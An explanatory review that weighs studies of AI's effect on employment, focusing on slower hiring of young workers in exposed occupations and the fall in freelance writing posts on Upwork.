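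Workers may have high theoretical exposure scores even though their employers barely use AI. If the exposed group includes many such workers, losses among the rest would be hard to see. Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, avoided this problem in *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026) by using the company's score for observed AI use. They found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The difference between exposed and unexposed workers was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although their method could only have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point or more.

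Their score is also incomplete, because it reflects only what people do with Claude. But the null results from observed use and theoretical exposure have different weaknesses, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

In June 2025, Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the study that found large losses among young workers, used CPS data to compare more and less exposed jobs. According to a summary from Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Chandar, Gimbel, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and Dominski and Lee all found at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs. Chandar evidently thinks a serious loss for one age group is compatible with a small effect overall.

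Dominski and Lee fit oddly in that list because, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), they found that rising AI exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Both descriptions can be fair if the association is real but small. The result for hours matters in any occupation where people can lose some of their work without losing their job.

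Employers could also be paying less rather than employing fewer people. In Apollo's study, the economists Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on what people do with Claude. They detected no effect on employment but reported a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in high-exposure occupations. They seem to mean that pay ended up 6.7 percent lower than it would have been, not that the growth rate itself fell by 6.7 percent. Their estimate of the total loss, $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, comes to about $4,800 per worker, which is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary.

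That would be a large effect, but some of the details make it hard to attribute to AI. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect among top earners and a 24.3 percent decline among service workers, whom one would not expect chatbots to hurt most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay adjusted little in ADP's records.

### How AI could add jobs

Employment can hold up even while AI takes over tasks, because the firms that use it may grow. Suppose an agency has ten writers and ten people who find clients and manage projects. AI halves the time an article takes, the agency cuts its prices, and orders rise 60 percent. The agency now needs eight writers (10 × 1.6 × 0.5) and sixteen other staff. Its total staff has grown from 20 to 24, although it employs a fifth fewer writers.

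Using data on American firms, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that demand for occupations highly exposed to AI fell relative to others. But firms that became more productive employed more people across all occupations, so AI's overall effect on employment was muted.

Hampole and colleagues also found that demand for an occupation falls more when AI can do more of its tasks on average, but less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the rest. A bookkeeper who no longer types in invoices might spend the time chasing late payments, while a translator who only translates has less other work to move to. However, they measured exposure from 2010 to 2023, so nearly all of their evidence concerns older machine learning rather than chatbots.

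Johnston and Makridis, in *AI, Output, and Employment*, come closest to showing that AI has raised employment. They used administrative records of essentially all US employers to compare industries across states by how exposed their occupations were to AI. For example, insurers in one state might employ mostly claims clerks, whose work AI can do, while insurers in another employ more salespeople. They found that output rose 7 percent for each standard deviation of extra exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average local industry and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others.

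Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, but they did not find that gain where AI can do the tasks by itself. Advising a client on taxes arguably belongs to the first group, and writing a routine product description to the second. According to a ProMarket article on the same research, wages rise too, but most of the additional revenue goes to the owners of capital as profit.

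The timing makes these estimates hard to apply to generative AI. The effects begin in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when companies could first buy AI tools designed for business, according to Johnston and Makridis. The economy was also recovering from the pandemic that year, so industries with many office workers may have been growing quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. The data end in 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI use. The study is therefore good evidence that exposed industries were not shrinking up to then, but weaker evidence that AI made them grow.

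### Slower hiring

Some national data do point to losses. Ozkan and Sullivan, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared occupations' exposure to AI with the change in their unemployment rates from 2022 to 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The correlation was 0.57, so exposure statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in those changes. But the correlation would also reflect the slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, which affected many exposed workers.

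In a Cleveland Fed commentary, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) also reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. He attributes this to unemployed workers in these occupations taking longer to find another job, since exposed workers aren't losing their jobs any faster.

That can raise unemployment a good deal without any layoffs. If the share of workers who become unemployed each month is *s* and the share of unemployed people who find a job is *f*, the unemployment rate settles at about

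*s* / (*s* + *f*).

With a separation rate (*s*) of 1 percent and a job-finding rate (*f*) of 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If *f* falls to 20 percent, unemployment rises to 4.8 percent, even though employers haven't dismissed more workers. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

Kaymak's finding conflicts with the SIEPR figures, in which the most exposed workers did slightly better than the least exposed. The choice of exposure score probably explains part of the conflict, since even Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results varied by score. The SIEPR comparison also leaves out the middle three-fifths of workers, so it would miss any rise in unemployment among moderately exposed workers.

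Economists at the Richmond Fed also found that job finding had slowed more in highly exposed occupations. The decline was largest among people with a strong attachment to work, who normally find jobs fastest, but few unemployed people are in that group. In a Richmond Fed follow-up, workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the national decline in job finding, and less exposed workers for roughly half. AI can't easily explain why less exposed workers, such as roofers, are taking longer to find work, so most of the slowdown must have another cause.

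The Dallas Fed reached a similar conclusion from Current Population Survey data through September 2025. Employment had fallen somewhat among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it had risen or stayed roughly steady in other groups.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate of lost jobs

The most widely quoted estimate of AI's overall effect on US employment is a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, had estimated that AI eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month over the previous year and added back about 9,000.

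Peng's main innovation was to separate AI's potential to replace workers from its potential to assist them. According to Goldman Sachs, she combined a score for how easily AI could displace workers in an occupation with an index from economists at the International Monetary Fund. The index measures how far AI can assist people in work that still requires their judgment or social skills. Jobs that score high on displacement and low on the index are candidates for substitution. Employment has been rising in jobs where AI is more likely to assist people.

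The economist then uses a regression to estimate how employment has differed with each kind of exposure, and converts the result into a number of jobs. For example, using invented numbers, if substitution exposure was associated with 0.5 percent lower employment across occupations with 5 million workers, the estimate would be 25,000 lost jobs. This method doesn't identify individual workers whom AI replaced. If employment in exposed occupations fell because of high interest rates or earlier over-hiring, and the model didn't account for that, the estimate of jobs lost to AI would include those losses.

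Goldman says the regression's estimate probably also overstates net job losses because it undercounts some of the hiring that AI creates elsewhere in the economy, according to AllMind's news summary, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by June the figure had fallen by almost a third, to about 11,000 a month. The June figure covers losses in "AI-affected industries", so it may not be strictly comparable with April's.

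Even the larger estimate, a loss of 16,000 jobs a month, is compatible with the null results. It amounts to 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.12 percent of roughly 160 million US jobs. If all of those losses fell on the most exposed fifth of workers, about 32 million people, and nobody found another job, that group's unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 percentage points in a year, which is less than Massenkoff and McCrory could have detected. Goldman and the Budget Lab disagree less about what has happened than their headlines suggest, since Peng also describes the overall effect as modest.

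### Finding writers, designers and bookkeepers in the totals

None of these national studies gives a separate estimate for writers, designers or bookkeepers. Researchers mostly single out software developers and customer service representatives, two large occupations that are highly exposed to AI. For example, the SIEPR brief reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other occupations over the year to mid-2026. These results are only weak evidence about copywriting.

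Writers are too few to noticeably affect the national totals. Roughly one US worker in a thousand is a writer or author, so writers make up about half a percent of the most exposed fifth of workers. If one in ten writers lost all their work and looked for a job, unemployment in that fifth would rise by 0.05 percentage points. If half did, it would rise by 0.25 points, about as much as the difference between one exposure score and another in Eckhardt and Goldschlag's report. If half of all writers switched to other occupations, the dissimilarity index would rise by only 0.05 points.

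The Current Population Survey includes too few writers to reliably show a modest fall in their employment. It samples about 60,000 households a month, which would include only a few dozen writers, so the loss of one writing job in ten would change the answers of only a handful of people. Averaging over a year helps, but many households are surveyed for several months, so a year of data includes far fewer than twelve times as many different writers.

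Studies may not count designers as exposed to AI, because most exposure scores leave out image generation. A study can easily place illustrators in the comparison group, and it would then underestimate AI's effect if image generators were reducing their work.

The national results are more informative about accounting than about writing, because there are several times as many accountants as writers, and several times as many bookkeepers. If an occupation that employs one in a hundred workers lost a tenth of its jobs, unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers would rise by about half a percentage point, provided that the people who lost their jobs stayed unemployed. A collapse in accounting employment would therefore be hard to miss in these statistics. Losses among bookkeepers would be easier to miss, because whether a study counts them as exposed depends on the score it uses.

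The CPS also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A designer who loses her position and takes work in a restaurant is counted as an employed restaurant worker. A graduate who has spent six months looking for her first job, as a copywriter, has no previous occupation, so comparisons of unemployment by occupation leave her out.

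## The view that the loss falls on new entrants: payroll and hiring records

Unemployment rates by occupation miss people looking for their first job. Payroll records can reveal a drop in hiring among this group because they show how many people of each age firms employ. If firms have stopped taking on beginners, the number of 23-year-old copywriters should fall while the number of 45-year-olds stays steady.

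*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in its August 2026 revision, makes the strongest case so far that the loss falls on new entrants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in ADP's payroll records for AI-exposed occupations as a group.

### The 19 percent gap

The revised paper covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers kept only firms with pay records for every month, so that a company joining ADP would not look like new hiring. They used Eloundou's scores to sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

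From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young employees, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other group 110:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Young employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

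The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11 percent, not 19 percent, and part of the 19 percent gap may come from young people taking other work. For every 100 young employees in the sample in November 2022, 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by 2 percent. If both groups had shrunk by 2 percent, they would have ended at 56 and 42. The whole gap could therefore come from about five in every 100 young workers ending up in less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Young people still did badly overall, since employment grew in every older age group, with the largest rise, 11 percent, among workers aged 35 to 40.

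Earlier versions of the paper reported smaller gaps, of 13 percent using data to July 2025 and 16 percent using data to September 2025. Those figures came from a regression that compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, so a company that halved all its hiring because sales were down would not have added to the gap. The 19 percent figure has no such adjustment, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

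Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the simpler figure because it requires no modeling choices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, they also acknowledge that the within-firm estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data. Those estimates still point toward a loss among young workers, but their precision varies with the sample. The simpler figure avoids that problem but does not control for firm-level shocks.

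The size of the decline also depends on how the researchers handled missing data. ADP has no job title for roughly 30 percent of the workers in the sample. Where possible, the researchers filled in the occupation from the worker's earlier records, or from later ones if the earlier records had no title. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 12 percent with these additions and 8 percent without them. Using later records may exaggerate recent losses, because a clerk hired in 2022 has had more time to acquire a job title than one hired last month. The least exposed occupations grew either way, so filling in the titles didn't create the gap, though it may have changed its size.

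Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable setback. In firms that ADP has followed since 2018, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference was 5 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and at most about 3 points, in either direction, for every older group. Only the youngest group's difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. This contrast between age groups is probably the best evidence against explanations that would affect a whole occupation. If companies needed fewer accountants overall, for example, we would expect 40-year-old accountants to lose jobs too.

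More recent figures suggest that the drop in employment may be reaching workers in their late twenties. In Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* report for July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was down 3 percent from a year earlier, the 34th straight month of decline, while it was flat in the least exposed jobs. Among workers aged 26 to 30, it fell 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8 percent in the least exposed, a wider gap than in the younger group. Someone who missed out on a first job at 24 in 2023 is now about 27, so this is what one would expect if that generation never caught up, but a single month's comparison can't establish that.

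The loss also falls more heavily on young women, mainly because of the jobs they do. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which runs the public dashboard with ADP, about 65 percent of young women in the sample work in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, against about 50 percent of young men. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed fifth has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year for young women and 2.5 percent for young men. But young women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed fifth, so the gap in growth rates between the most and least exposed jobs is similar for women and men.

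### Fewer hires, not more departures

A firm's young workforce can shrink because more people leave or because fewer arrive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring and departure rates by dividing the number of people who joined or left over a year by the number employed at the start. Since 2022, hiring and departures have slowed at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the employment gap between the two groups comes from hiring.

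Fairly small cuts in hiring can produce a large gap because young workers turn over quickly. A firm with 100 junior employees might lose 40 percent of them each year as they leave or grow too old for the group. Hiring 40 replacements a year would keep the number at 100, but hiring only 36 would reduce it to 96 after one year, about 94 after two and 92 after three. The firm would then have 8 percent fewer junior employees without having dismissed anybody.

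Other records also suggest that the loss falls on new entrants. Using Census Bureau data, Tucker (2026) found in *You're (not) Hired* that early-career employment in the state-level industries most exposed to AI fell mainly because of reduced hiring. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that firms adopting an AI coding assistant hired fewer junior programmers but did not lose more staff.

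A general slowdown in hiring could have caused some of this decline without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hurt that age group most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree. They also found one among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is smaller and more volatile. Entrants to less exposed jobs also depend on hiring, but they had no such decline.

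Atkinson and Yamco checked the result against the Current Population Survey (CPS) in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, published by the Dallas Fed. Because the survey includes few young workers in any one occupation, they divided occupations into thirds by AI exposure, widened the age range to 20–24, and averaged each figure over 12 months. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of young people employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 to 15.5 percent, a relative decline of about 5 percent. The declines in ADP's records are larger, but they cover a different age range, period and grouping of occupations.

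Unlike payroll data, the CPS follows people before they are hired. Atkinson and Yamco found no increase in the rate at which young people in exposed jobs became unemployed, and unemployed people in that group found work about as easily as those in other groups. But among people entering the labor force, for instance straight from college, the share who found an exposed job in their first month of looking fell by more than 3 percentage points from November 2023 on. The share held steady for the least exposed jobs. This matches the ADP evidence on hiring and comes from a sample that doesn't depend on who buys payroll software.

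The effect is also small for the country as a whole. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if every young person missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. The national studies that found no effect could easily have missed a change that small.

California's unemployment insurance records give a somewhat different picture because they capture layoffs rather than hiring. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted new claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's last job. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. The most exposed group filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase was not statistically significant. A later monthly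 update of the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* showed claims from occupations with high observed AI use falling by about 2 percent.

Claims did rise among some groups. People with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations filed roughly 13,000 claims a month when ChatGPT came out, more than 22,000 in July 2023, and about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by over 50 percent and stayed elevated. These increases are hard to separate from the technology industry's post-pandemic layoffs. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' occupations began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. The technology slump is a weaker explanation for the claims that remained high in 2026.

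The method can detect layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Hyman and colleagues identified six large employers that had announced such layoffs. Claims from their workers jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

The findings that layoffs rose among graduates and that departures did not increase could both be true, even of the same firms. Departures include people who quit, and workers quit less when jobs are scarce. If quits fall from 30 to 20 per 100 workers while layoffs rise from 5 to 8, total departures drop from 35 to 28.

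Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in unemployment claims among young people from exposed occupations. This is weak evidence against the view that new entrants are losing out, since young workers are less likely to claim and may not have worked long enough to qualify. People who have never had a job can't claim, and neither can most freelancers.

Young people who got hired don't seem to have accepted lower salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young hires. But their records cover only base pay, so smaller bonuses or less overtime wouldn't show up.

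### Automating and complementary use

If AI is causing the gap, the gap should be wider where people use AI to replace work than where they use it to assist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. Anthropic counts a conversation as automating if the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, or keeps feeding back errors until Claude has fixed them. It counts a conversation as complementary if the user works on a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check finished work.

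The researchers estimated how employment changed with each type of use, holding the other type and total use constant. The table gives the percentage change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 for each additional standard deviation of use. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. "Later data" combines three releases of Anthropic's data from September 2025 to April 2026.

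| Age | Automating use, March 2025 data | Automating use, later data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8\* | −8.4\* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6\* | −4.1\* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8\* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4\* | +2.4\* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4\* |

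Using AI to automate work is associated with large job losses among the youngest workers and very small ones among older workers. Using it to complement workers is associated with no clear change for the young and modest job gains for those over 40. A general slump in office jobs would not obviously produce this pattern, so it supports AI as a cause more strongly than the exposure scores alone do.

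The measure of complementary use is a little odd, though. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance and repair workers rank among the occupations with the most complementary use, although few of them are likely to use Claude on the job. The score depends on the share of an occupation's conversations that are complementary, so a handful of people asking how to fix a boiler could make it high. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little Claude use, so this probably doesn't explain them.

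Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labor force, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This fits the AI explanation, but states that use a lot of AI may also have large technology industries, which were shrinking for other reasons.

### Textbook knowledge and experience

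Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI would hurt beginners and spare their supervisors because beginners rely more on codified knowledge and supervisors more on tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and learned from courses and manuals, so language models, which learn from text, should be good at reproducing it. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from watching experienced colleagues, and much of it is never written down.

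A new accountant knows the rules for depreciating equipment, which a chatbot can also state. Her supervisor knows those rules too, and knows that one client always forgets to mention its second warehouse. If AI supplies the rules cheaply, the firm needs fewer people who know only the rules, while the supervisor can handle more clients.

To test this, the researchers scored each occupation on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score is based on the education a job requires and how much it relies on subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score is based on required experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

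The evidence is weaker for the part of this theory about beginners. Once the researchers accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the relationship between codified knowledge and entry-level employment was no longer statistically significant, but the relationship between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remained. Occupations that rely on textbook knowledge usually employ graduates, so it is hard to separate AI's effect on codified knowledge from some other problem affecting young graduates.

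The researchers present all six main findings as descriptive and warn that they haven't estimated AI's causal effect. The gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, but shrinks by about half when they account for education. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also following different trends before ChatGPT.

### Accountants, designers and writers in the ADP data

Most of the evidence on individual office occupations comes from software development and customer service. In both, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen noticeably while employment of older workers has grown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard gives separate figures for only two other occupations, stock clerks and home health aides. The paper's appendix adds a few more charts, including one for marketing and sales managers, which is a poor guide to what has happened to beginning copywriters.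 None of its employment charts covers accountants, bookkeepers, designers or writers.

The overall gap, however, doesn't depend on software. In firms that ADP has followed since 2021, employment growth among young workers was 19.3 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 points without technology firms. Customer service representatives, the second-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth, may account for much of the remaining gap, but the paper's robustness checks don't include dropping them.

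Accountants are the fourth-largest occupation in the most exposed fifth, which also includes bookkeepers, billing clerks, marketing specialists and public relations specialists. Accountants and auditors are also among the occupations with the most use of Claude to automate work. They may have suffered the kind of loss Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, but their exposure doesn't show that they did. Employment of young workers rose in about 30 percent of the occupations in that fifth, and accounting could be one of them.

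The researchers repeated their analysis for jobs that are hard to do from home and again found slower growth for young workers in the more exposed ones. Those jobs include bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists, so the result is only an indirect hint about bookkeepers. A large fall among receptionists could produce the same result with no change in bookkeeping.

Graphic designers, art directors and advertising managers are in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, so the study does count designers as exposed. Employment of young workers in that fifth also fell well behind that in the least exposed occupations. The researchers tried five other exposure scores, including one for image generation, which partly addresses the complaint that exposure scores ignore pictures. With every score, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13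 percent. But each fifth contains well over 100 occupations, so the trend for designers could have been very different from the average.

Writers are too few to appear among the 50 largest occupations in any of the five groups. Many are also freelancers, whom ADP's records leave out.

### Whether the gap extends beyond ADP's clients

Compared with American employers in general, the sample of ADP clients has a larger share of manufacturers and wholesalers, a smaller share of shops and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than national surveys do. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew 6.3 percent, about twice as fast as nationally, perhaps because the sample includes only firms that survived.

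Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly Census Bureau survey much larger than the CPS. In ADP's data, employment growth among young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the ACS, it was only 2.2 points lower. The margin of error for the ACS estimate runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so the estimate can't rule out the absence of a gap. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, to match ADP's sample, made almost no difference.

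One possible reason is that young people found exposed jobs at firms outside the sample. A start-up founded in 2024 might hire a junior marketer whom an established company turned down. The researchers got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients. If so, the payroll data capture the drop in hiring at firms in the sample but not the jobs young people found elsewhere.

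Changes in the survey itself also contributed. The Census Bureau revised how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights used to scale the 2024 responses up to the whole population. Without these weights, the gap in the ACS was 4.7 points rather than 2.2, still far below ADP's.

Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In those sectors, employment of young workers grew 24.5 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed according to the ACS, but 7.4 points slower according to ADP. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where growth was slower in the most exposed occupations by 21.3 points in the ACS and 23.1 in ADP's data. The ACS estimate for these sectors is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 7 to 35 points, but it excludes zero. Accounting firms, advertising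 agencies and publishers are all in this group, so young people's difficulty getting exposed jobs at such employers is probably not limited to ADP's clients.

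## Whether the fall in freelance buying lasted beyond 2023

If clients had only been experimenting with ChatGPT in its first year, demand for writing on the platforms would have recovered by about 2025. If they had moved their simplest work to ChatGPT for good, postings would have dropped once and stayed low. If they were still learning to use AI while the models improved, postings would have kept falling.

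On Upwork it continued, at least for content writing, a category that includes blog posts, articles and scripts.

### Upwork postings up to mid-2026

Staff of OpenAI and Upwork published the most recent figures in November 2026, in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They sampled almost 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from between January 2025 and June 2026 and used a language model to sort them into Upwork's work categories. They compared each category's share of the conversations with its share of Upwork job posts. Content writing accounted for 14.5 percent of the conversations and, in the first half of 2026, 1.3 percent of the posts.

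Its share of posts had fallen by 0.57 percentage points since the first half of 2025. That sounds small, but the share was only about 1.84 percent to begin with:

0.57 / 1.84 ≈ 0.31.

Content writing therefore lost 31 percent of its share in one year, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of work.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of posts, early 2025 | Share of posts, early 2026 | Relative change |
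|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.18% | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 0.85% | 3.96% | 3.80% | −4% |
| Financial planning | 3.72% | 0.47% | 0.37% | −21% |
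| Video and animation | 1.02% | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Mobile development | 0.18% | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

Graphic, editorial and presentation design hardly moved, while illustration and web design each lost more than a tenth of their share. Accounting and bookkeeping slipped by 4 percent. Upwork counts marketing copywriting, editing and translation separately from content writing, and none of them lost as much as 0.1 percentage points, so the steep fall doesn't extend to every kind of writing. (In a category as small as content writing, though, even a loss of 0.09 points would be a 7 percent fall.)

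A category's share of job posts can fall even when its number of posts doesn't, because the share also depends on how many jobs clients post in other categories. If Upwork's total postings had grown 45 percent over the year, content writers would have had as many posts as before. For graphic designers, total growth of a little over 1 percent would have been enough. The boom in mobile development can account for graphic design's whole loss of share. When mobile development is excluded from the total, graphic design's share rises by about 1 percent, while content writing's still falls by 29 percent and accounting's by 2 percent.

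The study doesn't give the total number of posts, but posts across Upwork seem to have fallen between early 2023 and early 2025, since it reports that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the overall rate. *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, cites an independent analysis of 2.2 million Upwork postings. It reports that writing posts fell 32 percent in 2025, the most of any category, while translation fell 20 percent and web and mobile development 13 percent. This is a second-hand report, and it covers a different period and a broader category than content writing. Still, it suggests that the number of writing jobs fell, as well as their share of all posts. Some of that fall reflects a slump across the site, since writing fell only about 22 percent relative to web and mobile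 development.

The decline since early 2023 looks larger still. The OpenAI and Upwork researchers estimate that content writing's share of ChatGPT activity in early 2025 was roughly three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If content writing was about 14.5 percent of ChatGPT activity in early 2025, it made up nearly 5 percent of Upwork posts in early 2023 and had lost about three-quarters of that share by early 2026. This rough estimate leaves out any drop in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients tried AI for a few months and then went back to their writers.

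The study can't show that AI caused the decline. It has no comparison group, and it compares posting shares only from early 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show whether content writing was already losing share before then.

### How well ChatGPT use predicts lost work

If clients are replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, the kinds of work people do most in ChatGPT should be declining on Upwork. The researchers tested this on 63 categories of work. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023 and called the result AI intensity. A category fits simple substitution if its intensity is above 1 and its share of Upwork posts had fallen by late 2025, or if its intensity is below 1 and its share had risen.

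In 43 of the 63 categories, share fell if people use ChatGPT heavily for that work and rose if they don't. About half the categories would probably have fit this pattern by chance, so it is real but weak. Of the 20 exceptions, six gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use and 14 lost share without heavy use.

AI may still have caused some of those 14 losses. People can build websites with specialized AI tools, such as Lovable and Bolt, and ChatGPT conversations don't capture that use. The sample also covers only individual consumer accounts, not company subscriptions, and it includes many personal requests, such as bedtime stories, that nobody would have hired a freelancer to write.

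The method is also slightly biased against finding substitution, because it uses the early-2023 share of posts to calculate both a category's AI intensity and its later change in share. A category that was unusually busy in early 2023 will appear to have low AI intensity and will also tend to lose share afterward, which puts it among the exceptions.

New AI-related jobs, which ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI output, don't seem to be making up for the lost writing work. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52 percent higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. But between 2023 and 2025, AI-generated writing and several other writing tasks made up a shrinking share of these posts, while video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation grew.

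### Upwork's case that the losses are temporary

Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. OpenAI sells the software that may be replacing freelancers, and Upwork makes money when clients hire them, so both benefit if the public believes that AI changes freelance work more than it eliminates it. The subheading of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which announced the study, mentions shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets, but no losses. The content-writing figures are more credible because they go against that interest. Less reassuringly, the companies published shares without total postings, which Upwork must have.

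Upwork had been more optimistic in June 2025. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) describes AI substitution as real but "limited and transitional", based on how freelancers' earnings in each category over the previous six months compared with a year earlier. It identifies substitution in content writing and marketing copywriting, and in photography, where businesses had begun to use image generators. Earnings grew more than 5 percent in graphic and presentation design, accounting and bookkeeping, and financial planning.

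This is better news for designers and accountants than the posting shares, because earnings measure what clients paid. The two measures can diverge when clients post fewer but larger jobs. That may have happened in financial planning, where earnings were growing in early 2025 but the share of posts then fell by a fifth, although the work could also have declined later.

Content writing lost almost a third of its remaining share over the following year, so the decline has not so far been "transitional" for writers. Upwork calls the losses limited because the affected categories account for a very small percentage of clients' spending on the site, but that percentage may be small partly because those categories have lost work.

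Upwork also cites an October 2024 survey of 673 clients, in which 66 percent expressed high trust in work from freelancers who use AI and only 26 percent trusted work from AI alone. Distrust of AI working alone could eventually bring clients back to human writers, but a survey of Upwork's clients can't include people who were happy enough with ChatGPT to leave Upwork.

### Whether the same firms bought AI instead

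Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used payment records, which can show what a client did after it stopped hiring in a way that job postings can't. Stevens works at Ramp, which provides businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and so could see what individual firms paid to freelance platforms and AI companies from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The sample consists of firms that bought something on Upwork, Fiverr or five similar platforms in each of the first two quarters of 2022. AI spending means payments to OpenAI or Anthropic.

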